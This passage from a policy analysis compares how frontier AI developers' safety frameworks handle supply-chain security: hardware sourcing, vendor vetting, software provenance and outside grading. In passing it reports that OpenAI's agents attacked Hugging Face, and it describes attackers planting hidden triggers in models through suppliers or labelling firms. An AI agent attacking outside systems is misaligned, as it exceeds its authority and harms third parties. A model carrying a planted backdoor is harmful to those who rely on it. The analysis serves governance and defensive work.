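A Roadmap goal is also temporary. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October 2026 the company completed a goal on finding jailbreaks, and that it removed the goal from the Roadmap on 19 October. Anthropic would likewise remove a future goal on suppliers after meeting it, and only the Risk Report rule would then discourage the company from letting the new control lapse.

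Anthropic points to its Frontier Compliance Framework as part of how it meets requirements such as California's SB 53, and its Responsible Scaling Policy leaves the law's definitions and thresholds to "separate compliance frameworks". Any commitment about suppliers that California could enforce would therefore most likely be in the compliance framework. Neither the policy nor the February announcement indicates whether the framework contains one.

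thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts criticism of the compliance framework by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin calls it a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. If he is right, the gap matters for theft as well as misuse, because an attacker can steal a model that only the company's staff use. His criticism does not cover suppliers.

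### OpenAI's supplier clause

Appendix C.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, calls for "sourcing hardware and software from reputable sources" and for "continuous vetting and monitoring of third-party suppliers and software libraries". The clause is titled "Software Supply Chain Integrity", but its text includes hardware. Unlike Anthropic's 2024 plan, it is not limited to employee devices, so it should cover servers and accelerators too.

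The clause applies when a model reaches the High threshold in any of OpenAI's three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The controls must be in place during development, and OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold. This gives it some time to prepare, but probably not enough to re-equip a data centre.

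OpenAI's framework sets no supplier standard for models that reach the next threshold, Critical. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls. Anthropic's version 2.1 had a similar gap, because it required ASL-4 security for the most dangerous models without defining it.

It is debatable how binding the supplier clause is. The list of practices opens with "We will require", and under the main part of the framework, OpenAI must require controls that meet the standard in Appendix C.3. But the appendix is titled "Illustrative safeguards, controls, and efficacy assessments", and OpenAI cautions in the appendix's introduction against reading it as a "definitive or comprehensive list". OpenAI could therefore argue that supplier vetting is only an example of what it might do.

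The stronger reading is that the security practices are mandatory. In the same appendix, OpenAI introduces its safeguards against misuse as "possible examples" that it "could consider", but it uses no such language for the security practices. OpenAI may also have warned that the list is incomplete only so that it could add measures.

Even on this reading, the clause gives OpenAI a lot of discretion, because it does not define "reputable". Gigabyte was an established hardware maker when a breach revealed vulnerabilities in its firmware, so a reputation test alone would probably not have excluded it. The word "continuous" is more useful, because a company that checked a supplier only before signing the contract would violate the clause.

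An employee who suspects a breach can report it, and OpenAI promises to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". It also promises to have outside auditors check its security controls regularly and to publish a summary of the findings. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decisions on safeguards, though the board can reverse them. If OpenAI confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements. It must then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

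OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, after its agents attacked Hugging Face (covered in a later section). It does not seem to have published a new version yet.

### The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is both the company's published framework under California law and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice. It covers smaller-scale harms than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. But it has no clause on vetting suppliers or buying hardware.

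OpenAI's list of security measures covers the protection of unreleased weights, access to them through software interfaces, insider threats, and security assurance. These are four of the five headings in the Code of Practice's security appendix, so OpenAI seems to have written what the regulator asked for. OpenAI describes the list as "non-exhaustive", so leaving out procurement does not mean it has stopped vetting its suppliers.

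A few of OpenAI's measures touch on the supply chain. OpenAI screens and trains contractors as well as employees, though screening a contractor does not assess the security of the firm that employs them. It also uses access controls and inspections to protect the buildings that host its models. OpenAI has ISO 27001 certification, but the framework does not specify which of that standard's supplier controls it applies.

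The division between the two frameworks weakens the supplier clause because California's penalties apply to the published framework, which for OpenAI is the Frontier Governance Framework. A regulator might point out that OpenAI says the two frameworks "together describe" its practices. OpenAI could reply that it uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where it goes beyond what the law requires, and the regulator would probably have the harder case.

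OpenAI could still add a supplier clause to its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework. It has to reassess the framework at least once a year and publish any material update, with its reasons, within 30 days, so it could not later remove the clause without the public noticing.

### A doubtful purchase under each document

Suppose a developer runs short of network cards and buys several hundred from an unfamiliar reseller that has no record of their previous owners. Engineers install the cards in the developer's own servers, which hold a model above the relevant threshold, and nobody checks the firmware.

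Under version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic would have had to explain why it trusted the network cards. Without a good explanation, it would have failed the lifecycle criterion, which could ultimately have led to a pause in training. The 2024 plan would not have covered the cards, because network cards in a server are not employee devices. Under version 3.4, the purchase would be a breach if Anthropic had described a relevant check in a Risk Report and then stopped using it without disclosing the change. The purchase could also break the promise to maintain ASL-3 protections, but only if those protections had included such a check or the purchase weakened them overall.

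OpenAI's Preparedness Framework currently gives the clearest answer. It would be hard to call an unknown reseller with no records a reputable source, or to reconcile skipping the checks with continuous vetting. An employee could report the purchase, and OpenAI would have to investigate. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, a regulator would have to argue from OpenAI's general promise to protect model weights from compromise, and would probably need evidence that the cards had put the weights at risk.

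## What Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, xAI and others have committed to in writing

The frameworks of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA contain few promises about hardware, although these companies could in principle make many. Google, Microsoft and Amazon choose the equipment in their data centres, unlike developers that rent their servers, and NVIDIA designs accelerators that many other developers use. Amazon describes how it selects and tracks its hardware suppliers, but only in a summary of its existing practice. Google and Microsoft mostly describe how secure a model should be and don't specify what this requires of suppliers.

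### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026, the fourth version it has listed since May 2024. The framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards, and recommends a security level for each. The security levels follow RAND's scale, with an extra step called Security Level 2+ that adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

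RAND attaches demanding supplier measures to its levels, but Google does not adopt them. Google says in a footnote that it is referring to RAND's security goals and principles "rather than the benchmarks (i.e. concrete measures)". The table compares what Google says each level may include with the supplier measures RAND lists.

| Level | Capability for which Google recommends it | Measures that Google says the level may include | RAND's supplier measures at the corresponding level |
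|---|---|---|---|
| 2+ | Serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation | Insider-risk teams, background checks, review of training data for tampering, isolation of untrusted inputs, simulated attacks, round-the-clock incident response | Security review of every new vendor |
| 3 | AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress | Steps to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving | Software inventory; suppliers with sensitive access as secure as the developer; hardware only from reviewed makers |
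| 4 | AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | Isolation of the weights, stronger data-centre security, fewer points of attack | SLSA Level 3 for all software; source-code audits of all hardware |

Google may well take some of the measures in the last column already, but its framework does not require them. This choice is defensible, since Google quotes RAND's caution against treating its lists as a standard, and a company with Google's resources may have better options than those on a general list. But it leaves outsiders with much less to check. An auditor can establish whether a company keeps a software inventory, but to decide whether its security is "generally aligned" with SL3, the auditor has to judge which attackers would fail.

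A few of the Level 2+ measures could apply to suppliers anyway. Background checks and identity verification for "personnel with sensitive access" would help against a planted contractor, if Google counts contractors as personnel. Reviewing training data for signs of tampering addresses the attack in which someone at a labelling firm teaches the model a hidden trigger. Another measure is processing untrusted inputs in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems. This can contain a malicious file but probably does little against a malicious dependency, because software usually treats its own dependencies as trusted. Google introduces all of these measures with "may include", so it could leave out any of them.

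The level is also only a recommendation. Google can accept a model's risk without reaching the recommended level if it decides that its security is adequate for another reason, such as matching the security of comparable models. If the whole industry neglected server firmware, Google could cite that to justify neglecting it too. For Level 4, Google writes that the whole field must adopt the standard, much as Anthropic treats SL4 as a recommendation to everyone.

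Google's reasons for choosing Level 2+ help explain why it has no hardware rules. It thinks the people who would gain most from a stolen model that helps with biological weapons are unlikely to be as capable as the crime syndicates that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. It concedes that well-resourced states might want a model that helps with cyberattacks, but it expects defenders to adapt and thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much. States are the most likely attackers of server hardware, so a company that does not aim to stop them has less reason to adopt hardware rules.

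This reasoning is about theft, but Google's security measures are also meant to prevent "unauthorized modification" of the weights, which Google says may allow someone to remove a model's safeguards. An attacker who gets in through a supplier could modify the weights without taking anything out of the data centre, so limits on outgoing data would not help.

Google says it implements "state-of-the-art security mitigations" using its company-wide security infrastructure and its Secure AI Framework, a general approach to protecting AI systems. The safety framework links to a page on each. Any supplier checks described there would fall outside the commitment, and Google could presumably edit the pages without issuing a new version of the safety framework.

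The framework also gives outsiders little role in deciding whether Google's security is good enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the Level 2+ standard an improvement but criticises the framework's reliance on "internal judgment with limited external accountability". If Google bought unchecked network cards, like the developer in the earlier example, it would break no rule on hardware sourcing, dependencies or vendors in the framework's security sections. A critic would have to argue that the cards had taken Google below the recommended level, and Google could answer that it still considered its security adequate.

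### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) rates a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and calls for stronger security at the top two ratings. Microsoft published the first version in February 2025 and revised it a year later to account for the EU's Code of Practice and the new laws in California and New York. OpenAI's compliance document has the same title but is unrelated.

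Microsoft bases its security on the fact that it "operates the infrastructure on which its models will be trained and deployed". It calls its approach "full-stack", with safeguards for the infrastructure, the model and the system around it. Running its own infrastructure removes one outside party, the cloud provider, but Microsoft still has to get processors, memory, network cards and firmware. Microsoft's framework has no rule on where the company gets these components or how it checks them.

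At the high rating, Microsoft's security should protect against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is close to RAND's SL3. Its examples are restricted access to the weights, encryption, several layers of defence, and simulated thefts, with outside testers where appropriate. These measures could stop an attacker who enters through a supplier's product or account, but only after the attacker is inside.

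Microsoft says its requirements at the critical rating "will likely include" tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth between machines that hold weights and the outside world. Like Anthropic's 2024 plan, the workstation requirement would protect the devices employees use, though Microsoft does not mention choosing the manufacturer. The bandwidth limit is probably more useful against a compromised supplier, because it slows theft regardless of how the thief got in. Microsoft has not named a speed, but at one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about three months to transfer. The limit would not protect against tampering.

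Microsoft's framework addresses software dependencies only by citing outside standards. Microsoft promises to apply security best practices "as relevant and appropriate", and its examples include NIST SP 800-218, SOC 2 and RAND's report on model weights. NIST SP 800-218 includes advice on suppliers, so citing it is the closest Microsoft comes to a commitment on third-party code, but Microsoft decides which recommendations are relevant. Unlike Google, Microsoft does not exclude RAND's concrete measures. It calls RAND's scale of security levels "a benchmark to guide robustness requirements" but does not commit to a particular level.

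Microsoft's framework requires outside experts who evaluate a model to "meet relevant security standards", but it does not specify those standards or set a comparable condition for other vendors or their staff. Microsoft chooses how much access to give evaluators according to the model's risk. Some get access through an interface, while others only review tests that Microsoft has run. These measures reduce the danger that someone steals an evaluator's login and uses an unreleased model.

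Microsoft also adapts models built by other companies. It screens such a model for signs of dangerous capabilities if its own additional training used more than a third as much computation as the original training, or more than a third of 10^25 calculations if the original figure is unknown. The screening uses benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. A third-party model is also part of the supply chain, because its maker, or an intruder at its maker, could have planted a hidden trigger. A model with such a trigger may perform normally on these benchmarks, and lighter retraining would not reach the threshold for screening.

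Outside its framework, Microsoft reports that it has added a deputy chief information security officer function for "Supply Chain and Third-Party" to its cybersecurity governance council. This suggests that the company treats supplier risk as a distinct responsibility. However, creating the post sets no rule about suppliers, and Microsoft could reorganise the council without breaching its framework.

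### Amazon

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers suppliers much more extensively. It has no date or version number, but it cites the commitments AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024, so it must be later than that. Amazon promises to revisit the framework at least once a year, which is hard for outsiders to verify without a date.

An appendix on Amazon's existing security practices covers "Hardware and software supply chain security". Amazon says that "component suppliers and sub-assembly firms are carefully vetted and tracked" by a dedicated team. The company uses contract manufacturers to make most of its servers, switches and routers, but it designs many of the critical components itself, down to the silicon, which gives it more control over the design than an ordinary buyer would have.

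Amazon also says it sends assembled racks to central storage and distribution sites around the world instead of directly to the cloud region that will use them. If racks went straight from the factory to a region where a developer trains its models, an intelligence service that wanted to tamper with that region's servers would know which shipment to intercept. With central storage, it cannot easily tell at the factory stage where a rack will end up, so it would have to tamper with many racks, which costs more and increases the risk of discovery. The precaution does not help if a component supplier builds the same flaw into every unit.

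The appendix also describes the Nitro system, a set of specialised chips and firmware that handles storage, networking and other functions in place of a server's main processor. Amazon says that the design makes human access to the Nitro modules and the main board impossible, and that outside reviewers have validated this. All of Amazon's accelerator servers for AI, including those with GPUs, use Nitro. The system mainly limits what Amazon's own staff can do on a running machine. Amazon relies on vetting and tracking, rather than Nitro, to establish that components are genuine when they arrive.

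For software, Amazon copies open-source components into internal repositories, where a central system scans and manages them. Amazon does not say whether it also blocks direct downloads from public indexes. If it does, an automated build cannot fetch a malicious release directly from one. Amazon also requires a second person for every code change and provides isolated build environments, which would make it harder for an attacker with one stolen account to add code unnoticed. Amazon does not mention a software inventory or signed provenance records in the appendix.

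Amazon's personnel rules mostly cover its own employees. The company checks their backgrounds as far as local law allows and monitors how they use sensitive resources. Only "screened personnel" with particular jobs and approvals can enter the data centres, and these could include a supplier's technicians. Amazon also separates the teams that build and run the data centres from those with access to the software on the machines, which would help against an attack like the one that reached Target through its ventilation contractor. The framework does not require suppliers to screen their own workers, and Amazon sets no security conditions for the outside firms and academics who test its models.

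Amazon lists these supplier controls in an appendix that it calls "a brief summary of existing baseline security controls", and it does not commit to any of them. Its commitments are in the main part of the framework. If a model reaches a threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research, Amazon will add safety and security measures and will not release the model until they are adequate. The security measures "will build on" its current practices, but Amazon does not promise to keep each one. For example, it could start shipping racks directly to their final region without breaking a commitment.

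If Amazon had bought the unchecked network cards, the purchase would contradict its claim to vet component suppliers carefully. That would be embarrassing, but harder to call a breach than the same purchase under OpenAI's supplier clause. Amazon's framework does not mention California's SB 53, so it is also unclear whether a regulator could treat the appendix as part of the framework that the law requires Amazon to follow.

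Amazon's approach is better timed for hardware. Amazon says its controls already apply throughout the company, whereas OpenAI's supplier clause depends on a capability threshold. If Amazon's statement is accurate, it vets the makers of its servers before anyone knows which models will run on them.

Outside its framework, Amazon has made a stronger claim to cloud customers about its own staff. AWSInsider (2024) reported on a blog post by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, about protecting customers' AI data, including model weights. One of the goals was that "the infrastructure operator must have no ability to access" this data. AWS said the protection covered all Nitro-based machines, including those with GPUs or Amazon's own accelerators. For a developer that rents these machines, Amazon's employees are a supplier's personnel, so the claim addresses a risk that the developer cannot remove by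 vetting its own staff. However, Amazon made the claim in describing a product, and any enforceable promise would have to come from the customer's contract.

### NVIDIA

NVIDIA supplies other developers with accelerators, so a weakness in its products could affect many of them at once. Its framework covers only the AI products it makes. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that applies from August 2025 and states that NVIDIA has no frontier models in development. It defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, so a model that only equalled the best competitor would not count.

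If a model shows frontier capabilities before release, NVIDIA will "initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel" and ensure "rigorous security protocols". NVIDIA's framework does not specify what these protocols include, and it sets no rules for sourcing hardware, vetting vendors or screening suppliers' staff. A developer that wants assurance about the firmware in its NVIDIA GPUs would have to look for it in the company's product documentation or negotiate it in a contract.

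NVIDIA's framework mentions provenance only for training data. NeMo Curator, the company's tool for preparing datasets, records where data came from and how engineers filtered and changed it. These records could help trace poisoned data back to a supplier. For software, NVIDIA offers containers, which package a model with the libraries it needs and separate it from the rest of the machine. A container keeps those libraries consistent, but if one of them is malicious, every copy of the container will include it.

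NVIDIA leaves the choice of controls largely to its engineering teams, because it considers it infeasible to prescribe controls for so many different products. Teams instead give each hazard a score by multiplying three numbers:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Each of the three factors can be at most 4, so the maximum score is 64. Malicious firmware in a training cluster could plausibly be permanent, take effect instantly, stay hidden and occur at random, so it would score 4 on each of the last two factors. But if the team considers it very improbable, its frequency score is 1 and its total is 16. An intermittent fault of medium probability that develops rapidly, is hard to detect and occurs at random would score 18. The formula can therefore rank deliberate sabotage below an ordinary malfunction. This makes it a poor fit for supply-chain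 attacks, which are rare and which attackers try to hide.

NVIDIA lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination as the hazards of frontier models. These are all harms that a model might do to others, and the list does not include sabotage of the model itself, although NVIDIA publishes models for anyone to download. Nobody needs to steal these models, but if an attacker altered one before publication, the change would reach everyone who used it.

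### Meta, xAI and other developers

On 8 April 2026, Meta introduced the Advanced AI Scaling Framework to replace its Frontier AI Framework. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" of the old one. Meta then assessed its Muse Spark model under the new framework and concluded in the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 28 April, that its safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks enough to release the model in its Meta AI product. That conclusion does not establish whether Meta bought its servers from vetted manufacturers or whether a supplier's employee could access the model's weights.

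At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies for their most advanced models, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies, so at least eight signatories had none. The twelve include xAI, the Canadian developer Cohere, the Emirati technology group G42, the South Korean internet company Naver and Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming. Being on METR's list does not mean a company has supplier rules, since Amazon and NVIDIA are both on it and differ greatly in this respect.

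The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list, so by METR's count none had published such a policy by December 2025. They may still vet their suppliers without announcing it. The developers must adequately protect any models that fall under the EU AI Act's security rules, whether or not they publish a policy.

A company that has yet to write a framework can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a "hypothetical frontier AI developer". The "we" used throughout does not refer to a real company. The template draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, and the November 2025 version also draws on California's SB 53. METR does not consider the template state of the art and cautions that it may not fully comply with either the Code or SB 53.

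The template's summary of security measures, like the Code, focuses on theft. In the August 2025 version, METR lists encrypting the weights, limiting unmonitored internal access and protecting against insiders. For models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, METR proposes RAND's SL3 "security goal". A company that copied this wording would, like Google, adopt a RAND level without necessarily adopting RAND's supplier measures.

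METR's template requires these protections only for models at least as capable as some model whose weights are public. This threshold makes more sense for theft than for tampering. A thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free, but an attacker might still plant a hidden trigger in a mediocre model if a bank or a government department relied on it.

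## The commitments compared

Amazon describes its hardware suppliers in far more detail than OpenAI does, but OpenAI promises more. Which company ranks higher depends on whether describing current practice counts as making a commitment, so a comparison needs fixed rules that another reader could apply to the same texts.

### Coding rules and results

Each row of the table covers one version of one document. Practices that a company describes elsewhere do not count, and neither does an outside standard that it cites without committing to a particular part. The columns follow these rules:

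- Hardware sourcing: "yes" if the company restricts where it gets physical equipment, or vets the firms that make or sell it.
- Equipment covered: "all" if the wording applies to hardware in general, otherwise the kinds of equipment it names.
- Software provenance: "yes" if the company calls for a record of where code came from or how someone built it. Scanning for known flaws does not count, nor does buying from reputable sources.
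- Continuous vetting: "yes" if the company keeps checking suppliers after it has chosen them.
- Trigger: the point from which the supplier measures apply, or "always".
- Binding or illustrative: "binding" if the company writes that it will or must take the measure, "illustrative" if it offers the measure as an example, an expectation or a non-binding plan, and "descriptive" if it only reports what it does now.
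- Outside check: "yes" if the company has to let an outsider examine its security controls, even if the check does not single out suppliers. Weaker arrangements appear in words.

A dash means that the document has no supplier measure for the column to describe.

| Company and document | Hardware sourcing | Equipment covered | Software provenance | Continuous vetting | Trigger | Binding or illustrative | Outside check |
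|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | Yes | All | No | Yes | Always for vendor reviews, ASL-3 thresholds for hardware | Binding aim, illustrative measures | Planned audits |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 security plan (October 2024) | Yes | Employee devices | Yes | No | ASL-3 thresholds | Illustrative | Simulated attacks |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | No | – | No | No | – | – | Only through reviews of some Risk Reports |
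| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Yes | All | No | Yes | High threshold | Binding, but open to dispute | Yes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | No | – | No | No | – | – | ISO 27001 certificate |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | No | – | No | No | – | – | No |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | No | – | No | No | – | – | Outside testers "where appropriate" |
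| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (undated) | Yes | Servers and network equipment | No | Unclear | Always | Descriptive | Review of one design (Nitro) |
| NVIDIA, Frontier AI Risk Assessment (2025) | No | – | No (training data only) | No | – | – | No |

Slightly different rules would change some of these cells. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers edit their frameworks, counts a present-tense statement of practice as the strongest kind of commitment because policies usually express standing duties that way. Under that rule, Amazon's supplier vetting would be binding. "Descriptive" fits better here because Amazon makes its commitments in another part of the document. Amazon's phrase "vetted and tracked" could also mean either that a team keeps monitoring suppliers or only that it knows where their parts are.

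Among the documents that have not been replaced, only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Amazon's framework cover the sourcing of servers. Only Anthropic's non-binding plan covers software provenance. A company could build a complete commitment from these documents by combining OpenAI's continuous vetting and audits with Anthropic's provenance records, and applying them to every model from the start, as Amazon says it does with its own measures.

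METR reprints security passages from eleven frameworks as they stood in December 2025. The passages from Meta, xAI, Magic, G42 and Cohere contain no rule on choosing suppliers or buying hardware. xAI says its standards are sufficient to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor" but doesn't name them. However, METR shortens OpenAI's supplier clause to the heading "Secure Development and Supply Chain" and leaves out Anthropic's lifecycle criterion. It may have cut similar clauses from the other five frameworks, so the table omits them.

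### Why the documents differ

Nine documents from six companies are too few for a statistical test, though they are enough to cast doubt on some simple explanations.

Owning data centres does not reliably predict whether a company has rules about servers. Amazon owns data centres and has such rules, while Anthropic rents and its plan covers only employee devices. But Google and Microsoft own data centres and have no such rules, and OpenAI, which is not a cloud provider, has a clause that covers all hardware. Chip design is an even poorer guide. Amazon, Google and NVIDIA all design accelerators, yet one of them has the most detailed account of hardware suppliers in the table and the other two have no supplier measures.

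At least at OpenAI, the law a document was written for matters more than infrastructure or company culture. OpenAI's voluntary framework has a supplier clause, but the framework it wrote for regulators thirteen months later does not. Differences between companies cannot easily explain the omission, because OpenAI wrote both documents. The threat of a fine under California law may have contributed to it.

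The law explains Microsoft's lack of a supplier rule less well, because the security passages METR quotes from before the 2026 revision have no such rule either. It also does not explain why Anthropic dropped its lifecycle criterion from a policy that leaves legal compliance to a separate document.

Companies may also withhold information for security reasons. Naming the manufacturer of a server board gives attackers a target, and describing a firmware check may help them evade it. This is a good reason to leave out names and methods but a poor reason to have no supply-chain clause at all, since a clause can be worded, as OpenAI's is, to give an attacker almost nothing. Amazon, which has as much to protect as anyone, even explains how it routes its server racks, perhaps because cloud customers want to know. Secrecy therefore probably explains the lack of detail better than the lack of commitments.

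How a company expresses its security commitments seems to explain more. Some companies state which attackers they intend to stop and leave the measures open, while others list measures and say little about the attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) separately graded companies for stating how strong their security should be at each level of capability, and gave G42 90 percent, Google DeepMind 75 percent and OpenAI 10 percent. On supplier measures, OpenAI ranks above Google. Anthropic moved from listing measures towards specifying attackers when it rewrote its policy in 2026, and dropped its supplier measures in the process.

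The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes the differences between frameworks to the early stage of the field, and some of the variation may have no deeper cause.

### How outside assessments treat suppliers

Several groups have compared or graded the frameworks, but none reports a separate score for supply-chain security. They include it in security as a whole or in a broader category.

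METR records which of nine common elements each policy contains but does not grade them. It finds weight security in eleven of twelve policies, all except Naver's, the same count as in its March 2025 edition. By this method, xAI's single claim about its standards counts as much as Amazon's long appendix. METR's list helps readers find the relevant passages, but it cannot show which developers have stricter supplier rules.

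The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a company survey. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

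The four indicators behind these grades are risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Supplier controls could affect the treatment grade, but a panel could ignore them. Anthropic got the best grade a few months after dropping its lifecycle criterion. The index leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, so the company with the most detailed account of its hardware suppliers has no grade.

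The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets for an earlier edition show how hard it is to decide what is binding. In one sheet, the institute describes OpenAI's security controls as illustrative examples. In another, it treats independent audits, which are among those controls, as a requirement of OpenAI's framework. It also notes in the second sheet that Meta's and xAI's 2025 frameworks mention no internal or external audits.

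Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI produced the most detailed grading. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and scored twelve frameworks on each, from 0 to 100 percent. One researcher gave the initial scores for most criteria and another for governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" an action. Overall scores range from 8 percent for Cohere to 33 percent for OpenAI and 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54 percent.

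Supplier measures fall under "containment", the protection of models against theft. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon the highest containment score, 74 percent, followed by Microsoft with 49 and Anthropic and OpenAI with 40 each. Meta scored 10 percent, and xAI and Naver scored zero. The researchers credit Anthropic for six categories of baseline security, including supply chain, but they assessed version 2.2 of its policy, which still required it to review vendors. The containment score is a poor substitute for a supplier score, since Microsoft earned its points for measures such as restricted access and encryption. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

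An assessment of older commitments shows a similar gap. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent overall but only 17 percent for weight security, where eleven companies scored zero. The three weight-security indicators cover cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights, but none restricts where a company buys its servers.

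Zhu traces 710 commitments across twelve revisions and codes whether each became stronger, became weaker, moved elsewhere or disappeared, then compares the changes with what the company told its readers. Zhu calls a change silent if a reader could not learn from the company's account that the commitment had changed and in which direction. By that standard, 64 percent of material changes were silent. The share falls to 30 percent if the account only has to name the commitment, or the general kind of commitment, without explaining the change. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed something, and companies were more likely to leave these unannounced than improvements.

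These figures cover all kinds of commitments, and security is one of nine categories. A language model did the first round of coding, and no human coded the material independently of the author, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The findings about Anthropic are more useful for studying supplier clauses. According to Zhu, Anthropic has published a redline, a copy that marks every edit, for each revision since version 2.2, so a reader could have seen that the lifecycle criterion was removed. Changes to Anthropic's compliance framework are harder to follow, because the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosts it and left only a changelog. If one of those texts contained a supplier clause, the changelog would be the only official record of it.

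### Verbosity and silence

A company can do well in a comparison of texts simply by writing more. Stelling and colleagues attribute Amazon's containment score to descriptions that fill nearly three pages and name specific encryption standards. A company with equally secure servers that published only one paragraph would have scored lower. A company can also publish a good procurement rule and not follow it. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results.

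Yes-or-no codes reduce the advantage of writing more. In the table above, OpenAI gets the same "yes" for one short clause on hardware as Amazon gets for several paragraphs. But the codes don't measure quality, so OpenAI's undefined term "reputable" counts as much as a rule that would exclude a bad supplier.

No coding scheme can show what a company does but does not disclose. Wang and colleagues gave NVIDIA and IBM zero for weight security because they found no adequate public evidence, which does not establish that either company leaves its weights unprotected. They acknowledge that most of the White House commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything, and that there can be good security reasons for saying little about insider-threat programmes or the protection of weights. The many "no" entries in the table likewise do not establish that a company lacks a practice. Google and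 Microsoft, for example, run some of the world's largest data centres and very probably do some vetting of the servers they buy.

The usual reply is that nobody can hold a company to a measure it has not published. If Google stopped checking the firmware of new servers, no outsider could point to a broken promise or even notice the change. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but regard that exposure as the accountability a framework should provide. Wang and colleagues add that companies could probably disclose somewhat more without harming their security or business. For example, a company could confirm that it vets the makers of its servers.

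The reply is right about the public, but it overstates the point. A cloud customer can enforce a private contract. The Future of Life Institute notes that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must also keep internal records of their safety measures for at least ten years and show them to the AI Office on request. A regulator could use these records against a company even if it had published nothing about its suppliers.

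Much of the disagreement arises because people use the comparison for different purposes. A journalist or legislator who wants to know what a company has promised can rely on the texts, and for them a missing clause is a real finding. For someone deciding where to store a valuable model, the same omission is weak evidence of actual practice, and a report from an auditor who had inspected the purchasing records would be much stronger. Stelling and colleagues write that outside audits can provide accountability even where a company avoids firm public promises. Audits may be more practical than public promises for supplier security, because an auditor could examine the manufacturers and the firmware checks in confidence and publish only whether they met a stated standard.

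## What developers report having done, and who has checked

A company's account of its security is better evidence of practice than a policy, because it describes measures already in place, though the company still chooses what to include. Amazon's appendix is one such account, and Anthropic has published several. OpenAI does not seem to have published a comparable account in 2026 of how it vets suppliers, screens packages or checks hardware, apart from its responses to particular compromises, which the next section covers. OpenAI has promised a public summary of outside audits, which would be a natural place for such an account.

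### Anthropic's account of ASL-3

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 Security Standard when it released Claude Opus 4, before it had determined whether the model needed it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls. Anthropic considered six kinds of attack, including supply-chain attacks. Its examples of supply-chain attacks were compromised software libraries, tampered development tools and attacks on cloud providers.

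The non-binding plan of October 2024 makes it possible to compare what Anthropic intended with what it later reported.

| Subject | Plan of October 2024 | Reported in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside packages | List all software components and scan every incoming package | Dependency scanning and package verification, with no mention of a full inventory |
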